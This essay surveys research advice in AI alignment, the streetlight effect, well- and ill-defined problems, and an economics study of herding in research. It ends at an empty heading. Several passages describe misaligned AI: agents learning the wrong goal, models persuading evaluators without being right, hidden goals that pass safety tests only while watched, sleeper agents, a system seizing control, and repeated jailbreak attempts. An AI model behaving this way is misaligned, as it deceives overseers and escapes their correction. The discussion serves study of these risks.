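# The advice to choose well-defined problems, and the streetlight effect in AI alignment research

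## Well-defined problems, ill-posed problems and the streetlight story

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. Senior machine learning researchers often advise newcomers to the field to choose a well-defined problem, meaning one stated so that competent people would agree on whether a proposed solution succeeds. Critics object that well-defined problems in alignment may not bear closely on the danger that motivates the work. They compare the newcomer who follows this advice to the drunk in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is there. The streetlight effect, named after the joke, means searching where it is easy to search instead of where the answer is likely to be.

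### The joke and its uses

In the usual telling, a policeman finds a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a while the policeman asks whether the drunk is sure he dropped them there. The drunk says he dropped them in the park, but the light is here. *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the story to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In that version, a man has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but searches for it around midnight in Copley Square because he can see better there. By 1945 the searcher was a drunk under a lamppost, in a joke dictionary quoted by another message in the same thread.

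The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into the philosophy of science in 1964, as "the principle of the drunkard's search". Kaplan had trained as a logical positivist and had come to think that philosophers of science were refining tidy reconstructions of scientific reasoning that explained little about how scientists reason. He thought the same habit spoiled much work in the behavioural sciences. Noam Chomsky later used the joke to defend science, saying that it does resemble the drunk but has no other choice, since nobody can search where they cannot see. More recently, the alignment researcher John Wentworth opened his essay *The Field of AI Alignment* with the joke and applied it to most of the field.

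Kaplan and Chomsky can both be right, because whether the drunk is foolish depends on what he knows. *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short blog post from The Universe of Disco, distinguishes two cases. Someone who knows that the wallet is in the dark alley wastes time under the lamp. Someone who does not know where it fell is right to try the lamp first, provided they are prepared to search the alley afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that the wallet has a 20% chance of being under the lamp and is otherwise in the alley, and that a full search takes one minute under the lamp and thirty in the alley. Starting at the lamp takes 25 minutes on average, and starting in the alley takes just over 30, even though the wallet is four times as likely to be in the alley.

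The joke also grants the drunk an advantage that researchers often lack. He would recognise his keys if he found them.

### What makes a problem well defined

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 document that gave the field its name, calls a problem well defined if a mechanical test can decide whether a proposed answer is valid. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky asked for much the same thing, a systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. A problem can meet either definition and still be hard to solve. Minsky noted that all such problems are trivial in one sense, because a machine could try every candidate until one passed, but he estimated that a full search of chess would involve about 10<sup>120</sup> move choices, far more than any computer could examine.

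Minsky also described a weaker condition, important in machine learning, in which researchers have only a comparator, a procedure that picks the better of any two attempts. A comparator does not make the problem well defined, because it sets no goal. But if its choices are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, then "progress" has a meaning. Many benchmarks work this way. They rank systems by a metric, a test that yields a number, but no particular number means that the underlying problem is solved. Researchers can therefore tell that they are making progress without having agreed on a goal.

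The fullest early account is by Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. Simon listed six characteristics of what he called "well structured" problems. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical process for applying it. The next three require that the solver can represent the start, the goal, every state and move worth considering, and any knowledge it might gain along the way. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's model of its actions' effects must be completely accurate. Finally, all of this must take only a practicable amount of computation. Simon declined to turn the list into a formal definition. A problem can have each characteristic to a greater or lesser degree, depending partly on the solver's power.

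An ill-posed problem, in the everyday sense (mathematicians have a narrower one), is a problem whose question, terms or test of success are still unsettled. Simon's example was designing a house. The architect starts with a budget, a rough number of rooms and no definite criterion for a good design, then recalls more requirements as the work goes on. For instance, the heating system must hold a certain indoor temperature on the coldest expected day. Once the architect has written that down, choosing the heating is an ordinary engineering task. At any given moment the architect is working on a well-structured problem, even though the project as a whole is ill structured. Simon even suggested that the world presents no well-structured problems at all, only ill-structured problems (ISPs), or in his words "only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers".

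So an ill-defined problem can become better defined, and much of the work of solving it goes into defining it. Simon also noted that people who solve the pieces of a problem separately tend to neglect how the pieces interact, so the finished house may violate a requirement that an earlier draft satisfied.

Two Berkeley professors were much more pessimistic in a paper published the same year, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973). They called problems with clear missions and clear tests "tame", and problems of public policy "wicked". To define the problem of poverty, a planner must decide whether it lies in low income, poor schooling, bad health or something else, and that decision also determines the remedy. The planner has no criterion for when to stop, and the people affected by a solution will judge it by different values. Rittel and Webber thought that choosing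 the measure of performance was the wicked part, and that it probably mattered more than searching for the best score. They also thought it morally objectionable to tame a wicked problem too early.

Simon's architect and the Berkeley planners disagree about the value of a neat formulation, though they do not flatly contradict each other, since a house has one client and a city has many publics. A neat formulation may record real progress in understanding, or it may leave out the contested part of the problem. The history of temperature has some of both. *Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024) recounts how scientists began with "hot" and "cold" and refined them into a quantity that anyone can measure repeatably. Yet setting a room to a particular temperature does not ensure that a person in it feels neither hot nor cold, so someone still has to check whether the measurement serves the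 purpose people originally had in mind.

### Three problems on the scale

Proving a stated theorem is close to the well-defined end. The statement is fixed, and a proof-checking program can verify each step of a proposed proof. Simon used theorem proving as an extreme case, but found that even it is not completely well defined, because a mathematician may borrow an idea from the proof of another theorem, a resource that nobody listed in advance. This makes the search for a proof less well defined but doesn't affect how a finished proof is checked. A proof checker also can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

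Machine unlearning, the attempt to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, lies somewhat further along. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines it formally. Let $D$ be the full training set, $D_f$ the part to forget and $D_r$ the rest. Exact unlearning means obtaining the model that the original learning algorithm would produce if run on $D_r$ alone. Approximate unlearning means altering the original model until it is close to that retrained model, without doing the retraining. Success is therefore judged by comparison with a model that developers could build in principle but rarely can in practice, because retraining a large language model costs too much, as *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) notes. The problem meets Simon's requirement of a definite criterion but not his requirement that the computation be practicable. The TOFU benchmark avoids this difficulty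 by working at a small scale. Its creators fine-tuned models on made-up questions and answers about fictitious authors, so that they could afford to train comparison models that never saw the data to be forgotten.

A slight change of wording turns unlearning into a much less well-defined problem, though it keeps the same name. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the Harry Potter books. Reviews, fan sites and newspaper articles contain much of the same material, so someone has to decide which data count as "the Harry Potter books". *Unlearning What Matters* mentions an attempt like this, after which analysts found residual traces of the books. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", would reserve it for cases with a precisely specified set to forget and retraining as the reference. It argues that many benchmarks reward a model for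 not disclosing the material when asked, which a developer can achieve without removing the data's influence. A survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), still lists what knowledge to erase or preserve, and how to guarantee forgetting, among the open challenges.

One worry near the ill-posed end is that training a system on a goal does not necessarily give it that goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with a small experiment. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had called for the same behaviour during training, so good performance there could not show which of the two the agent had learned.

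In the coin game, researchers can test the worry by moving the coin. There is no agreed equivalent for a general-purpose system. Researchers would first have to settle what it means for such a system to have a goal, and then what observation would rule out dangerous goals. They also disagree about how much the coin example proves. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no known example comes close to the degree of wrong learning that a catastrophe would require, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems. In another standard example, an agent collects keys and neglects the chests, and any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. This is a fair reason not to read too much into toy agents, but a system that can describe the intended goal will not necessarily act on it. The question remains ill-posed while informed people disagree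 about whether an experiment bears on it at all.

### The missing final test in alignment

A single alignment experiment can have a success criterion as clear as any in machine learning, but the larger aim of alignment research has no criterion that clear. The systems of most concern would be more capable than people in nearly every respect, and nobody has built one yet. Researchers therefore test their methods on the systems they have and must then argue, case by case, that the results will also apply to the more capable ones.

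Waiting for those systems would not remove the difficulty, because a failure might be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report* calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and a capable model with such goals could have reason to conceal them. Even *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which is sceptical about catastrophe, accepts that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to announce its plan. A good result on a safety test could then mean either that the system has the right goals or that it behaves well only while people are testing it. A failure might also be irreversible. Rittel and Webber observed that a chess player can lose a game and play another, whereas a city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. If a misaligned system took control away from the people running it,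 they might not get a second attempt. Researchers dispute how likely this is. Many lesser failures, such as a chatbot flattering its users, are visible and correctable, and developers can learn from them.

Many newcomers enter the field through programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with established researchers, or AI Safety Camp, which places them in project teams. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes typical recruits as recent computer science graduates who arrive by one of these routes or with a small grant and spend a few months on a first problem. That is long enough to run experiments against an existing test, but it may well be too short to find out whether a vaguer question can be tested at all.

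### Choosing a measurable problem and gaming a measure

Alignment researchers also worry about a different problem with measures, often called Goodhart's law, in which a measure tends to stop being a good one once people adopt it as a target. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the whole alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers use for training. For example, people want a self-driving car to drive safely and comfortably, but developers have to train it on some measurable substitute, and past a certain point a better score on that substitute can make the ride less safe or comfortable. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made language models better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

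In the streetlight story, the lamp shows the pavement accurately and would keep doing so however long the drunk searched. His mistake was his choice of where to look, and critics of the advice to newcomers have this mistake in mind. A researcher can make it by choosing a problem that matters little, even if the measure used for that problem is sound and stays sound.

The remedies also differ. *Alignment via Generalization* proposes judging a system on held-out proxies, which are other measures of the same objective that were not used in training. This could expose a model that has learned to persuade instead of answering correctly. It would not help a researcher working on a peripheral problem, whose work might pass every such check without bringing them any closer to solving the central one. Both errors can occur in unlearning research. A developer who trains a model to refuse questions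 about the forgotten data, and reports the higher benchmark score as forgetting, has corrupted a measure. A researcher who believes the main danger lies elsewhere, and works on unlearning only because retraining provides a clean standard of comparison, is searching under the streetlight even if the benchmark is flawless.

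## What senior researchers advise, and what the advice assumes

Researchers who tell newcomers to choose a well-defined problem mean different things by it. Some mean a problem with a number to improve, some mean one with a concrete goal, and some only mean a project that a beginner can finish within a week. Most also warn against work that is easy to measure but unimportant. The streetlight effect may therefore describe how people apply the advice better than it describes the advice as written.

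### Starting from a metric or from a goal

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave the version of this advice most focused on metrics in a 2022 guide to the machine learning field for people interested in AI safety. They wrote that the first step on a new machine learning problem is to define a good metric. Having one is a sign that somebody has reduced the problem to a manageable size. It also puts different methods on the same scale and lets researchers detect and build on improvements too small to notice otherwise. Hendrycks and Woodside were suspicious of metrics that rely heavily on human judges, who cost more than an automatic test, give noisier answers, and slow the cycle of trying something, learning whether it worked and adjusting.

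They did not think a precise formulation was enough. In their example, someone who wants to build a mail-delivery robot and begins with differential geometry has already gone wrong. In the 1980s many computer vision researchers treated object recognition as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probability and optimisation. Such mathematical questions can be as well defined as any, but answering them did not produce programs that recognised objects.

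They recommended starting instead with a "microcosm", a simpler problem that mirrors a harder one and is easier to make progress on. A team designing an aerodynamic racing bicycle can start in a wind tunnel, because the air there behaves enough like the air on the road. Some gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves between squares, simplify so much that they may teach researchers nothing about the harder problem. So relevance is already part of the advice, although researchers need judgment to tell whether a simplified problem is relevant, and a metric can't supply it. *Devising ML Metrics*, from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, likewise recommends metrics that correlate with progress on problems people care about. It treats a benchmark's qualities as factors multiplied together, so a weak connection to the real problem can ruin a benchmark that is cheap, convenient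 and hard to game.

John Schulman wrote *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) in December 2017 for research fellows at OpenAI, which he co-founded. He recommended that most people choose a goal that AI can't yet achieve and work on the problems in the way. The aim is to make something work for the first time rather than to make it work better. Schulman argues that researchers who take their ideas from the literature tend to have the same ideas as everyone else reading it, while an unusual goal leads them to unusual questions.

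Schulman's main example was his own doctoral work. He wanted a simulated three-dimensional robot to learn to run from scratch by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system improves through trial and reward. Meanwhile, DeepMind published a system that learned to play Atari games using Q-learning, and many researchers rushed to improve its scores. Schulman had already tried Q-learning and decided that it did not suit running. He stayed with policy gradients, another family of methods, and the work led to PPO, an algorithm that developers later used to train chatbots from human feedback.

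The running robot was a well-defined target, because anyone could see whether it ran. But Schulman warned against taking such a target too literally, because there is usually some uninteresting way to reach it. He kept robot-specific knowledge out of his algorithm as far as he could, so that it would also work on other problems. What he had to invent along the way mattered more than reaching the goal, as it had earlier in his doctorate, when he set out to make a robot tie knots. The most influential product of that project was a solution to a subproblem, planning the robot's movements.

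He also wrote that very able, hard-working people sometimes fail to do great research, and that the main reason is that they work on unimportant problems. He often saw projects that looked sensible but could at best improve a metric slightly. He thought small gains were worth having if they served a larger goal. Otherwise, the method should be simple. One that improves results by 10% should take about two lines of code, or nobody will use it.

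Beginners may also pursue a metric of their own performance. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei recalls aiming at first for as many conference acceptances as possible. He thinks this is a reasonable goal for someone applying to doctoral programmes or jobs, but he says he took it too far and did some incremental work in 2021 as a result.

### Advice for newcomers to alignment

In *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), Ethan Perez of the AI company Anthropic described two ways to choose a project. Working top-down, a researcher picks a problem and then looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, the researcher follows a technique or curious result that looks promising and works out, along the way or afterwards, which problem it might help with. Perez uses both, but thought that alignment researchers underrated the bottom-up way. He had seen many junior researchers spend a month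 reading about alignment and lose heart because somebody had a good critique of every idea. They could have used that month to run many small experiments, some of which take an hour.

One of his projects shows why he cares about speed. He wanted test questions that would reveal whether a model expresses a desire for power or has other undesirable traits. At first, crowd workers wrote the questions, and each round took about a week. He then spent a weekend getting language models to write them instead, and soon had hundreds of working tests. He considers it a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day, or if a project needs a month of preparation before its first result. He allows for exceptions, such as training models from human feedback, which he thought was worth doing even though it may have needed many months of staff time up front.

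Perez expected a purely bottom-up approach to work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gave them a good direction. He also thought it suited some subjects badly. Before Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to hide bad behaviour, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what kind of failure to demonstrate. No quick experiment could have settled that, because he was unsure which question was worth answering.

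One commenter objected that starting from whatever seems quick and whatever other people are discussing would reliably produce publications but make almost no difference, since somebody else would soon have done something similar. Perez replied that this depends on what the field lacks. He believes that some existing research programmes are promising but short of people, so a fast worker could double the good work done on one of them. He said that anyone who thinks the existing programmes are poor should not choose projects his way.

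Other alignment researchers tell newcomers to begin with the hardest part of the problem, but Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, advised the opposite in 2023. He had met many junior researchers who wanted to do "conceptual" work. He told them to assume that such work is useless until it ends in code or a theorem, and that they would have to take it that far themselves. He thought a senior researcher with intuitions from years of hands-on work might be able to think mainly about high-level solutions, but a beginner who planned to do so would predictably do nothing useful. The main exception he allowed was threat modelling, which means working out how advanced AI might lead to catastrophe, and he found most of that too vague as well.

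In the same guide, Ngo defended mathematical work on alignment as worth pursuing, though he was not optimistic about any particular line of it. He wrote that asking the right question often matters more than getting a concrete result, and pointed out that much of the work of inventing game theory was asking what the best strategy would be in a formal two-player game. His advice to beginners is mainly about the order in which to learn things.

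Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes that order explicit. In a September 2025 guide to learning interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, he sorted research skills by how soon people find out whether they have done them well. Feedback on writing and debugging an experiment comes within minutes or hours. Feedback on knowing when to abandon a direction takes weeks, and feedback on coming up with good ideas takes months. He advised people to learn the fast skills first and to "cheat" on the slow ones by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor. He suggested spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, then moving to sprints of a week or two and dropping each project unless it is going very well.

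The slowest skills make up much of research taste, the judgment researchers use to make open-ended choices such as which problem to work on. Nanda thinks taste is mostly learned, and that beginners should not worry about lacking it. He warns that beginners tend to become confident in their ideas well before they can recognise the bad ones.

Nanda's advice is the furthest from "pick a metric". He tells beginners to expect to spend more than half of a project working out what is happening, and says they need no plan as long as they are learning. The beginner's problem is small and chosen by someone else, but it may have no metric. He adds that many mentors have poor research taste, and that newcomers often take up topics the field has exhausted. He no longer recommends one topic he helped popularise, the study of tiny models trained on artificial tasks such as modular arithmetic. By December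 2025 he was pointing readers to a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers check their progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks they can do today that stand in for a larger safety goal.

Perez, Ngo and Nanda agree that a beginner's first problem should usually come from someone more experienced. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, written for his collaborators, Perez gives rough weights to what he looks for: 70% for getting ideas to work quickly and 20% for steering the project. Only half of that 20% is for deciding which research directions are important. For someone on a first project, he shifts the weight further towards execution, because he has usually done the steering himself.

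### How a precise problem helps a beginner

One of Nanda's suggested starter projects is to repeat an earlier experiment on a newer model. In the original, researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. The beginner checks whether the classifier still works on the newer model, and on what kinds of statement it fails.

Suppose the beginner writes down a prediction each afternoon, runs the experiment overnight and compares the two in the morning. After a month they have checked about twenty predictions, while someone whose question takes a year to resolve has checked none. Nanda compares training one's judgment to training a neural network, which needs many examples, and research provides few when feedback is slow. He suggests learning more from each example by asking afterwards whether a success came from luck, good execution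 or a good decision.

A beginner who replicates a published experiment also finds out early when something is wrong. The experiment worked before, so if the replication fails on the original model, the likely cause is a mistake in the beginner's code. Schulman recommended reimplementing papers partly for this reason. In original research, a good idea with one wrong detail can fail as completely as an idea that was never going to work. If the question is also unsettled, that adds a third possible explanation, and the beginner can't easily tell which is right. A clear test also helps the beginner decide when to stop. Perez thinks the projects that waste the most time are those that always seem to be making some progress but never produce a definite result.

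Early failure is better evidence that a project isn't working now than that its goal was a bad one. OpenAI's Universe project, which collected video games and web tasks for training AI agents, did not succeed. In an interview excerpted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman called it "a deeply correct idea, just a decade too early". A beginner who drops a project after two bad weeks has learned that it isn't working with their current tools and skill.

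A precise problem is also easier to supervise. A mentor who meets the beginner for an hour a week can't follow every decision, but can compare a result with the published one and ask why they differ. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much a weekly meeting helped. He tells juniors to predict their mentor's answer before asking a question, and to find out why when they guess wrong. This develops research taste faster than waiting for whole projects to succeed or fail.

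Finally, the beginner ends up with finished work to show employers. Nanda describes hiring as a bet made on little information, in which every applicant tries to look like a perfect fit. Finished public research is hard to fake, and an employer can assess it more easily if the question was clear and the comparison was fair.

Almost none of this requires the problem to be important. A person can learn to debug experiments and doubt their own results while working on a question that nobody needs answered, and Nanda tells beginners not to worry about the quality of their first projects. As training advice, "choose a well-defined problem" assumes little more than a competent mentor and cheap experiments. It assumes much more when the results are supposed to make AI safer, or when the starter project turns into a career.

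### Assumptions that held for ImageNet

Solving measurable problems advances a larger goal only if a better score means real progress towards that goal. The goal must also be well chosen, and small gains must add up to a large one, since most people produce small gains.

All of this held for image classification on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by what they show. Researchers ranked programs by how often they gave the right label. Few of them cared about sorting pictures of cats, but according to Hendrycks and Woodside, they found that a program's ImageNet score predicted well how useful it would be for other tasks, such as locating objects in a scene or tracing their outlines. The goal was also sound, because many industries wanted machines that could see, and researchers could use images to study how neural networks learn in general.

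The small gains also added up. The 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had no radically new component, as Schulman pointed out, but it combined many small improvements into a result that surprised almost everyone. Researchers working on images later developed designs, such as residual connections (which let a signal skip layers of a network), that also helped with text and speech.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* finds that ImageNet reliably supported better models for nearly a decade under intense competition, and says of benchmarks in general that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Thousands of people competing on one test might have been expected to learn its quirks and little else. The record of benchmarks is encouraging, but it comes from fields where researchers could try their programs on other tasks and see whether the progress was real.

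Reinforcement learning fared worse. Ashvin Nair, who worked on it at Berkeley and OpenAI, thinks most of the field's research from 2017 to 2022 did not pan out because the community had overfitted to its benchmarks, as he explained in the Latent Space podcast interview *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025). PPO dates from the start of that period and lasted, which fits Schulman's advice to use a test task without building the method around it.

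The assumption about measures can also become weaker as systems improve. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, discussed a puzzling gap between language models' performance on evaluations and their performance in real use. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, liked the idea that the real "reward hackers", those chasing a score at the expense of its purpose, were human researchers too focused on the evaluations.

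### Which assumptions are in doubt for alignment

It is harder to check whether a measure tracks the goal in alignment than it was in computer vision. Researchers could take a network that did well on ImageNet and try it on street scenes the same week, but nobody can yet try a safety method on the systems of most concern. Perez notes that even a current model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

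Many benchmarks also have more ordinary faults. In *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found large differences in quality, even among those that developers and policymakers rely on. Most scored highest on design and lowest on implementation. Better engineering could fix these faults but would not supply the missing comparison with future systems.

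Most of this doubt doesn't apply to some alignment problems. If a user can talk a model into giving dangerous help, the failure is happening now and a tester can see it. That is one reason Perez favoured work on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist attempts to make them misbehave.

People disagree more about whether a goal is well chosen in alignment than they ever did about ImageNet. Ngo's guide lists research directions that he thinks newcomers overrate, including John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions and an approach that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, defended in a book. Wentworth thinks that most of the field is searching under the streetlight. A beginner who borrows a mentor's problem is therefore taking a side in a dispute, perhaps without knowing it. Hendrycks and Woodside thought a project's effects were so hard to foresee that people should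 often fall back on the researcher's track record. A track record predicts fairly well who will produce good papers, but nobody has one for aligning systems more capable than people.

Even if experienced researchers disagree about what matters, a newcomer's first guess is unlikely to be better than theirs, so the disagreement is a weak argument for beginners to trust their own judgment. It is a reason to ask the mentor why the problem matters and what would change their mind. Schulman seems to regard the choice of goal as unsettled. According to Buteau's *Lessons from John Schulman*, he said on a 2026 panel that alignment includes specifying what people actually want from AI, and he distinguished tasks that are easy to verify from harder judgment calls.

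As for small gains, whether they add up depends on the danger. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* mentions an attack in which someone keeps trying variants of a forbidden request until the model complies. If $p$ is the attacker's chance of success and $N$ the amount of computation spent, the results follow a power law, roughly

$$-\log p = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. As $N$ grows, $p$ approaches 1, so a patient attacker eventually gets through. But a defence that doubles $a$ multiplies the computation needed for any given chance of success by $2^{1/b}$. With $b = 1/2$, chosen here for illustration, that is a factor of 4, and three such improvements make the attack 64 times as expensive. Against attackers with limited budgets, small gains add up very well. They are worth much less if a single success would be a catastrophe and the attacker can afford to wait.

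Gains in detecting deceptive models might not accumulate. Ten improvements tuned on models that deceive clumsily could all fail on one that deceives well. New technology could also make earlier work obsolete. Hendrycks and Woodside compared the arrival of deep learning to a tsunami that made most earlier methods for vision and language irrelevant. They doubted that anyone working on AI safety in the late 2000s could have invented a technique still useful in 2022, but they thought datasets and a larger community of people who cared about safety could have lasted.

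## How sensible individual choices can stop a field from exploring

A newcomer who takes a well-defined problem from a mentor may be choosing sensibly, and so may the next hundred who do the same, but together they can leave most of a field unexplored. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even if everyone is well informed and reasons correctly. The economists built a mathematical model of the effect, tested it in a laboratory experiment, and looked for it in forty years of research on the genetics of disease.

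### Why everyone takes the decent project

In the model, several people choose among projects of low, medium or high value. They know how common each kind is, but not which project is which. The game has two periods, and in each one the players choose in turn, seeing what earlier players chose but not what they earned. When a period ends, everyone learns the value of every project that somebody tried. In the second period, a player can choose the best project found so far or try a new one. Each player's total is the sum of their earnings from both periods, and players who choose the same project each earn its full value.

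Players who start with no information choose different projects. Every project looks equally good to them, so they lose nothing by choosing one that nobody else has taken, and doing so makes more results available in the second period.

Now suppose that everyone learns the value of one project before the game starts. If it is high, they all take it. If it is low, they avoid it and spread out over the rest. The interesting case is a medium project. In the authors' example there are five players and five projects, the values are 0, 6 and 15, and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. An unknown project is therefore worth on average

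$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 15 = 3.6.$$

A player who tries an unknown project in the first period, instead of taking the known 6, gives up 2.4 on average. In return the player has a 20% chance of finding a 15, which would be worth an extra 9 in the second period. That chance is worth only 1.8, less than the 2.4 given up, so the player stays with the medium project. If somebody else explores, the player has even less reason to do so, because everyone can use the result. All five players choose the medium project twice and earn 12 each, or 60 together.

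With no information, each player would have expected 3.6 in the first period. But the group would have tried all five projects, and the chance of finding at least one high project would have been $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. The best of the five would have been worth about 11 on average in the second period. Each player could then expect about 14.6 in total, and the group about 73. So the example meets both conditions for the streetlight effect, because the medium project is good enough to tempt each player and the group would have earned more without knowing about it.

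| What the group learns at the start | Expected group payoff | Chance of having a high project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 | 67% |
| One project is low | 67 | 59% |
| One project is medium | 60 | 0% |
| One project is high | 150 | 100% |

Economists call this free riding. A lone explorer would expect to lose 0.6 over the two periods and would get no compensation for raising the other four's combined expected earnings by 7.2.

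The loss comes from five people each acting separately on the same information, not from the information itself. A coordinator who knew which project was medium could put one player on it and send the other four to the unknown ones, for an expected total of about 77.

The effect also depends on how common high projects are. If the values and the share of medium projects stay the same, it appears only when the chance of a high project is between about 14% and 22%. If high projects are more common than that, players explore for their own benefit, and if they are rarer, the uninformed group no longer earns more than the group that settles for the medium project. A large field is more exposed to the effect than a small one. With fifty players and fifty projects, the lower limit falls to just under 2%, because the group makes more attempts and more people benefit from each find.

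### What players did in the laboratory

In December 2024 Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the game online with 180 participants, mostly students, recruited in Vienna. Groups of five searched five mountains for gems. Each mountain hid a topaz (60% of the time), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%), worth for example 1, 6 and 11. Players started 240 of the 720 rounds with no information, 240 knowing where one ruby was, 120 knowing where one topaz was, and the remaining 120 knowing where one diamond was.

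The main results come from the 480 rounds in which players could share a gem without loss. Groups that saw a ruby earned about 5% less than groups that saw nothing, and the share of hidden mountains they explored was 38.6 percentage points lower. In rounds that contained a diamond, groups that saw nothing always found one, while groups that saw a ruby found one 46% of the time. Adjusted for session and payoffs, the difference was 56 percentage points. Seeing a topaz made no detectable difference.

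In the first period, groups that saw a ruby earned about €5 more than groups that saw nothing, but in the second they earned about €8 less. Anyone who judged the policy after the first period would have thought it was working.

Players also explored more than the model predicts. A group that sees a ruby should not explore at all, but these groups tried 45% of the hidden mountains. The more risk-averse players were more likely to stay with the ruby. In a separate experiment in 2021 and 2022, described in an earlier draft by Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2022), seeing the medium option reduced individual earnings by 12% and the group's chance of finding the best option by 48 percentage points.

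### Rivalry pushes people outwards

If a project is worth less to latecomers, the known option attracts fewer people. In the worked example, if only three players can profit from the medium project, the other two must explore, and the group's chance of finding a high project rises from zero to 36%. If only one player can profit, four explore and the chance is 59%.

The laboratory results followed this pattern. When three players could share a gem, seeing a ruby no longer affected earnings, but it still lowered exploration by about 20 percentage points. Discovery fell by about 24 points, though this estimate is imprecise because there were only 90 relevant rounds. When only the first player to choose a mountain could earn anything, seeing a ruby had no effect on exploration or discovery.

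Science probably has less rivalry than that. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a finding that projects beaten to a result still receive about 79% as many citations as the projects that beat them.

A bigger prize for the first finder may not have the same effect as crowding out latecomers. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) had groups of four search a board for clusters of treasure. In one version, only the finder of a cluster's first treasure could use its location to look for the rest, much as a patent protects an inventor. Players put more effort into searching overall without this protection, although in theory it should have encouraged them to search for new clusters. Lampert and colleagues attribute this to a familiar bias, in which people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare events. Someone who has found nothing in ten searches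 may not care much that the eleventh prize is larger.

### Forty years of disease genetics

Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for the effect in real research using DisGeNET, a database that links genes to diseases and scores the evidence for each link. They counted a link as low-value if its score was below the 60th percentile, medium up to the 90th, and high above that. For each disease, they noted the best link found by 2000. Then they compared what happened across diseases up to 2019, controlling for disease type and number of publications.

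Two of the paper's cases show the expected pattern. People with Tangier disease have extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, which drew researchers' attention. The gene responsible was actually ABCA1, which a scientist identified only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, early work turned up only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely and found the gene, APC, in 1991. The two diseases had received similar numbers of publications. These cases are only illustrations, and they could have been chosen because they fit the pattern.

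The headline result, stated for the whole dataset, is that a medium-value early lead made a breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely than low-value leads alone did, and delayed it by 2.8 years. Those figures match an analysis of only the 3,355 diseases with more than 25 publications. The main analysis, of 4,760 diseases, gives a gap of 10.5 points and a delay of 1.7 years. If diseases with as few as six publications are included, the gap is about 4 points and could be due to chance. The introduction mentions 3,864 diseases and the data description 5,519, so a reader can't match the headline result to either sample.

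Diseases with medium leads might differ from the others in some way that also makes breakthroughs rarer. To address this, the study used mouse genes as the basis for an instrumental variable. Scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have a counterpart, because experiments on mice are cheaper. For each disease, the study calculated what share of the genes with mouse counterparts were medium-value. A high share makes an early medium lead more likely, for reasons of laboratory convenience. The effect estimated this way is much larger, at 60 percentage points fewer breakthroughs and a delay of almost 16 years. But the comparison group includes diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000, so this estimate doesn't measure the same thing as the 10.5 points. A disease whose candidate genes are mostly medium-value may also have fewer high-value genes to find, in which case the estimate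 still partly reflects differences between the diseases themselves.

The evidence that researchers narrowed their search is firmer. After the first medium-value discovery for a disease, the number of new genes explored per paper fell by about 24% relative to the average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. Exploration also fell when a closely related disease already had a breakthrough, which gave researchers good reason to think there was something to find.

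The evidence for delay is weaker among diseases that did have a breakthrough by 2019, where that doubt doesn't arise. For these diseases, a medium lead came with an extra delay of about nine months, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The role of competition is also hard to assess. The gap in breakthroughs was 16.5 points for diseases with few researchers and about 4 points for those with many, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be just as large for diseases with many researchers.

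### Neglected genes and missing tools

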